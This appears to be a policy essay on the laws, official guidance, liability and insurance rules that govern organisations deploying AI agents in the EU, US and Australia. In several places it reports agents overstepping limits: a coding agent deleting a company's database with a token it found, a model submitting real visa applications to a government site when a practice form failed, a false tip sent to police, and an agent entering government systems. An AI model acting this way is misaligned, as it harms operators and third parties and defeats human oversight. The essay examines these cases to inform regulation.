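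For critical services, the loss of benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because an agent would have to be reliable before it could work unsupervised. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for an assistant. It estimates that autonomous work in critical infrastructure would require success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and judged in March 2026 that no agent came close. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate of 99.999 percent would take about 300,000 representative runs without a failure. Until then, the electricity company can let the agent draft every dispatch plan but carry out only the parts that a dispatcher could reverse by radio.

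## Laws and official guidance

Few laws set duties for organisations that use AI agents, and the European Union has postponed the most detailed of them until at least December 2027. For now, an electricity company that doesn't let its AI agent operate switches is mostly acting out of prudence rather than because a law requires it.

Lawmakers have paid more attention to the companies that build models than to those that deploy them, although this kind of harm arises mostly at deployment. In the PocketOS case, a law requiring Anthropic to test its model more thoroughly might have made the deletion less likely, but it would not have narrowed the permissions of the token the agent found, or moved the backups.

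The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for anything other than personal purposes.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that rank emergency calls. An AI agent that demanded repayment of benefits would therefore be high-risk. Australia's Robodebt software, which also demanded repayment, would probably not be covered, because the Act excludes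 programs that only follow rules written by people.

Under European Union law, an agent is not high-risk merely because a power company uses it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component". A system now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Systems used only for efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify on those grounds alone.

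The repair-dispatch agent should qualify under the added clause because it could postpone a repair at a home with medical equipment, even though a supplier might sell it as a scheduling tool, which suggests its purpose is efficiency. The supplier could reply that the danger arises only if a dispatcher also overlooks the mistake. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying such systems were still in draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

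### What deployers will have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the main duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk system:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign competent people to oversee the system;
- manage the data that goes into it;
- monitor its operation and keep logs for at least six months;
- inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents;
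- inform affected workers, and people about whom the system helps to make decisions.

Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that most of the obligations are duties of care. A deployer has to monitor the system but does not have to guarantee that it will do no harm.

The article's duty to stop using a system is stricter. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, a deployer must suspend a system without undue delay if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. An electricity company can comply only if its dispatchers can still work without the agent, but the article does not require them to practise doing so.

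The duty to report covers only serious incidents. A malfunction counts as one if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If an agent's mistake blacked out a town for four hours, the company could argue that it didn't have to report the blackout because the disruption was reversible, unless someone died or another listed harm occurred. The company also might not have to report a mistake that a dispatcher caught before it did any harm.

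A company that adapts a general-purpose assistant to a high-risk job can become a provider as well, with duties to test and document the system. It then needs information from the original supplier. Under the Omnibus, that supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, which it can do in its terms of use. A separate clause requires the company to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, but a small utility may have little power to negotiate one.

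### What the Omnibus postponed

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including power supply and public benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as lifts and medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

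Some systems will remain exempt for longer. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same system afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A supplier that sells an agent to one utility in November 2027 could therefore sell it to 50 others in 2029. The exemption ends if the supplier significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model inside an agent would probably count as such a change, so suppliers have a reason to keep using an old model even when a safer one is available.

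Public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installed an agent in December 2026 could use it for more than three and a half years before the high-risk duties applied, nearly as long as Robodebt lasted. Data protection and administrative law would still apply during that time, as similar laws did in Australia during Robodebt.

Despite the delay, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes, but they mainly concern telling people when they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated material. The Omnibus also softened a duty already in force. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

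### Binding rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on how organisations may use AI agents. The most specific federal rules come from a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, keep them under human oversight and let people appeal the decisions. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using a system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver.

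These requirements would have addressed several of Robodebt's failures. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover a state benefits office, a private hospital or a power company.

In 2025, Montana passed one of the few state laws aimed at this risk, as part of an act whose main purpose is to protect the right to own and use computers from state restrictions. When an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The deployer may write the policy after the system is in use. A utility could comply by writing such a policy and still have no way to run its network by hand.

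Laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, leave out most such cases. California requires these developers to report critical safety incidents, but its officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law would not apply to a hospital whose agent cancelled 600 appointments. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation.

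### Proposals for reporting incidents

In October 2026 the White House created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. The task force soon declared that developers had a national security duty to report incidents and remedy them. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the report of this declaration mentioned no sanctions and no way to monitor compliance. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, later said mandatory reporting was under consideration.

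Three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices the same month. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

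Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August 2026. The department did not process any of them.

The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly, but these practices cover how advanced agents are trained and evaluated, not how customers use them. They also exclude cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. Excluding those cases helps researchers who study why models misbehave, but a company whose database has been emptied has to make the same repairs whatever the cause.

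The agencies also ask for reports of near misses. These reports can show which safeguards work. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden deletion 100 times and a permission setting blocks 99 of the attempts. Someone who sees only the completed deletion would miss the evidence that the setting usually works and that the agent needs it.

A reporting deadline helps only if the developer has noticed the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so a rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have saved only a few days. The same rule would have made more difference in Australia, where OpenAI's agent entered government systems in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory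 reporting of AI incidents*.

Australia's government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It will set up an AI safety regulator, but it has mostly promised only to consider new laws. These include compulsory reporting within fixed periods and making it a crime to develop a model that carries out harmful acts if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them.

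A candid report of what failed, and when engineers first knew, can be used against those who wrote it, including in lawsuits. Reed and colleagues add that careful monitoring creates evidence against an organisation that could plausibly have pleaded ignorance if it had monitored little. US aviation has reduced this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots and controllers report unintentional mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties.

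The task force discussed a similar idea for critical infrastructure on 12 November 2026. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members considered how to encourage operators to disclose security weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. An existing law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire the next month. The discussion concerned attacks on operators, not mistakes by their own AI systems, such as a utility's agent sending every crew to the wrong street.

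### Advice for organisations that use agents

Official guidance addresses the problem more directly than most of the laws do. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and other partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI, test it before use, keep people in charge and make sure the equipment can fail safely. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

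In 2026 the NSA published guidance on agentic AI, whose co-sponsors include CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance recommends protections but does not require them. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and independence before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls, and teach users their responsibilities.

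| Rule or guidance | Who it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Binding on those agencies |
| Montana's infrastructure provision | Deployers in Montana | Binding |
| California's frontier law | Developers of the most capable models | Binding |
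| US practices for control incidents | Developers | Voluntary |
| CISA, NSA and Singapore guidance | Organisations that use AI | Voluntary |

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force indirectly. Montana's law refers deployers to recognised standards, a customer can write guidance into a contract, and a court may ask why a company ignored a well-known warning. An operator that let a language model control a safety valve after December 2025 would find it hard to argue that no guidance had advised against it.

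### Liability and insurance

A company cannot usually escape responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Reed and colleagues describe a similar defence by the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected that argument.

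Other claims depend on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable precautions. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors may be unforeseeable. Courts could answer that a company need not foresee the exact error. PocketOS could not have predicted that its agent would delete a particular disk on a particular day, but any company that now gives an agent permission to delete its database can foresee that the agent might delete it.

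Clayton has said of developers whose AI products break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has also argued that existing product-liability and consumer-protection laws can deal with AI's harms. His statement does not settle how a court would divide responsibility between a model's developer, the maker of the agent and the firm that gave the agent credentials.

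The EU's new product liability rules are clearer about software, which they treat as a product from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective program will not have to prove that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, which also exclude data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have used them to recover the cost of its lost bookings. Software contracts also often cap what a supplier owes a business customer.

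Insurers can limit risky uses by charging more for them. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company with an unguarded agent loses its data every 200 days, or every 55 years if it adds a separate backup. If each loss costs $500,000, the backup reduces the expected yearly cost from about $910,000 to about $9,100. An insurer that knew these rates could charge a company with a backup a much lower premium.

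Insurers rarely know how often AI systems will cause losses, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, so some insurers exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for certain other policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. An exclusion may persuade a careful company to restrict its AI agent, but a small company that never reads the exclusion will take the same risk as before. If a loss bankrupts that company, its customers may get nothing.

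### Three agents under these rules

Suppose a coding agent deletes a small European car rental company's bookings. An ordinary coding agent will not count as high-risk under the AI Act even after December 2027, so the Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems will not apply. But European data protection law already requires the firm to have suitable protection against the accidental loss of customers' personal data, including the ability to restore it. The firm must also normally report a loss within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. An American firm in the same position would depend mainly on its contracts, ordinary negligence law and state privacy rules.

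A European grid operator whose agent dispatches repair crews will probably have to oversee the agent, log its actions and suspend it when it appears dangerous. These duties may never apply if the operator buys the agent before December 2027 and the design stays the same. An operator in Montana needs a written policy. Elsewhere in the United States, operators can choose whether to follow CISA's advice, but mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid apply whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

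When an outside agent enters a public portal, the portal's owner is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer, so it has no instructions, no logs from the agent and no way to suspend it. The owner's ordinary cybersecurity duties still apply. Laws against hacking usually require someone to have intended the access, which is hard to show if a developer's test went wrong. Australia's proposed offence would address this gap. In the United States, the task force told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected and prevent a recurrence. If the agent had belonged to a small business instead, rules for frontier developers would not have applied to that business.

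### Would stricter rules help?

Rules can delay systems that would do some good, such as a referral agent that makes fewer mistakes than hospital staff. They also burden small organisations most. If compliance costs €50,000 a year, a utility with a million customers spends five cents per customer, while one with 5,000 customers spends €10. The EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that the burden was heavier than it had expected. The US task force has a mandate to avoid overregulation, and officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* expect industry to lead in managing risk.

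These costs are a reason to match duties to an agent's permissions. Requiring the same paperwork for an agent that drafts repair plans as for one that carries them out would waste effort on the first. Reed and colleagues similarly think the AI Act imposes rigid procedures on some uses while missing risks that nobody had anticipated when it was written. They also fear that compliance will become box-ticking. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has appointed an overseer, but not that the overseer would refuse bad requests, which people in experiments often approve.

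They also object that regulation relies on the responsible organisation knowing the risks and being able to control them. A power company knows its network but not the weaknesses of the model it uses. The model's developer may know how it tends to fail, but not how the company will use it. If neither can foresee what an agent will do, they argue, oversight may satisfy the regulator without controlling the agent. They want regulation to cover the whole chain of suppliers.

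This criticism is strong against duties to predict an agent's errors, explain them afterwards or notice them in time. It is much weaker against duties to restrict the agent's permissions beforehand, because doing so doesn't require predicting its errors. Reed and colleagues accept this, and conclude that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough and that organisations have to use technical limits on what it can do. The AI Act's deployer duties emphasise human oversight more than such limits.

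*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes requiring a certificate for each deployment of an AI agent, much as an aircraft needs one before it can fly. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. The agent could operate only if all five scores reached the minimum for that country and sector, so a high score for records could not make up for a low score for human control. The authority could suspend the certificate after a serious incident.

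Such a licence suits a danger that depends on what an agent is permitted to do, because Saparning would assess the agent's possible actions and the people who supervise it as well as the model. But nobody has the failure rates needed to choose sensible minimum scores. The risk score also needs correcting, because Saparning defines it as the probability and severity of harm and then requires it to be high. Taken literally, this would favour the most dangerous deployments.

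Regulators could begin by requiring operators to hold drills in which they run the process without the AI agent, and to report the results. Operators can run these drills even if no one can predict the agent's behaviour.
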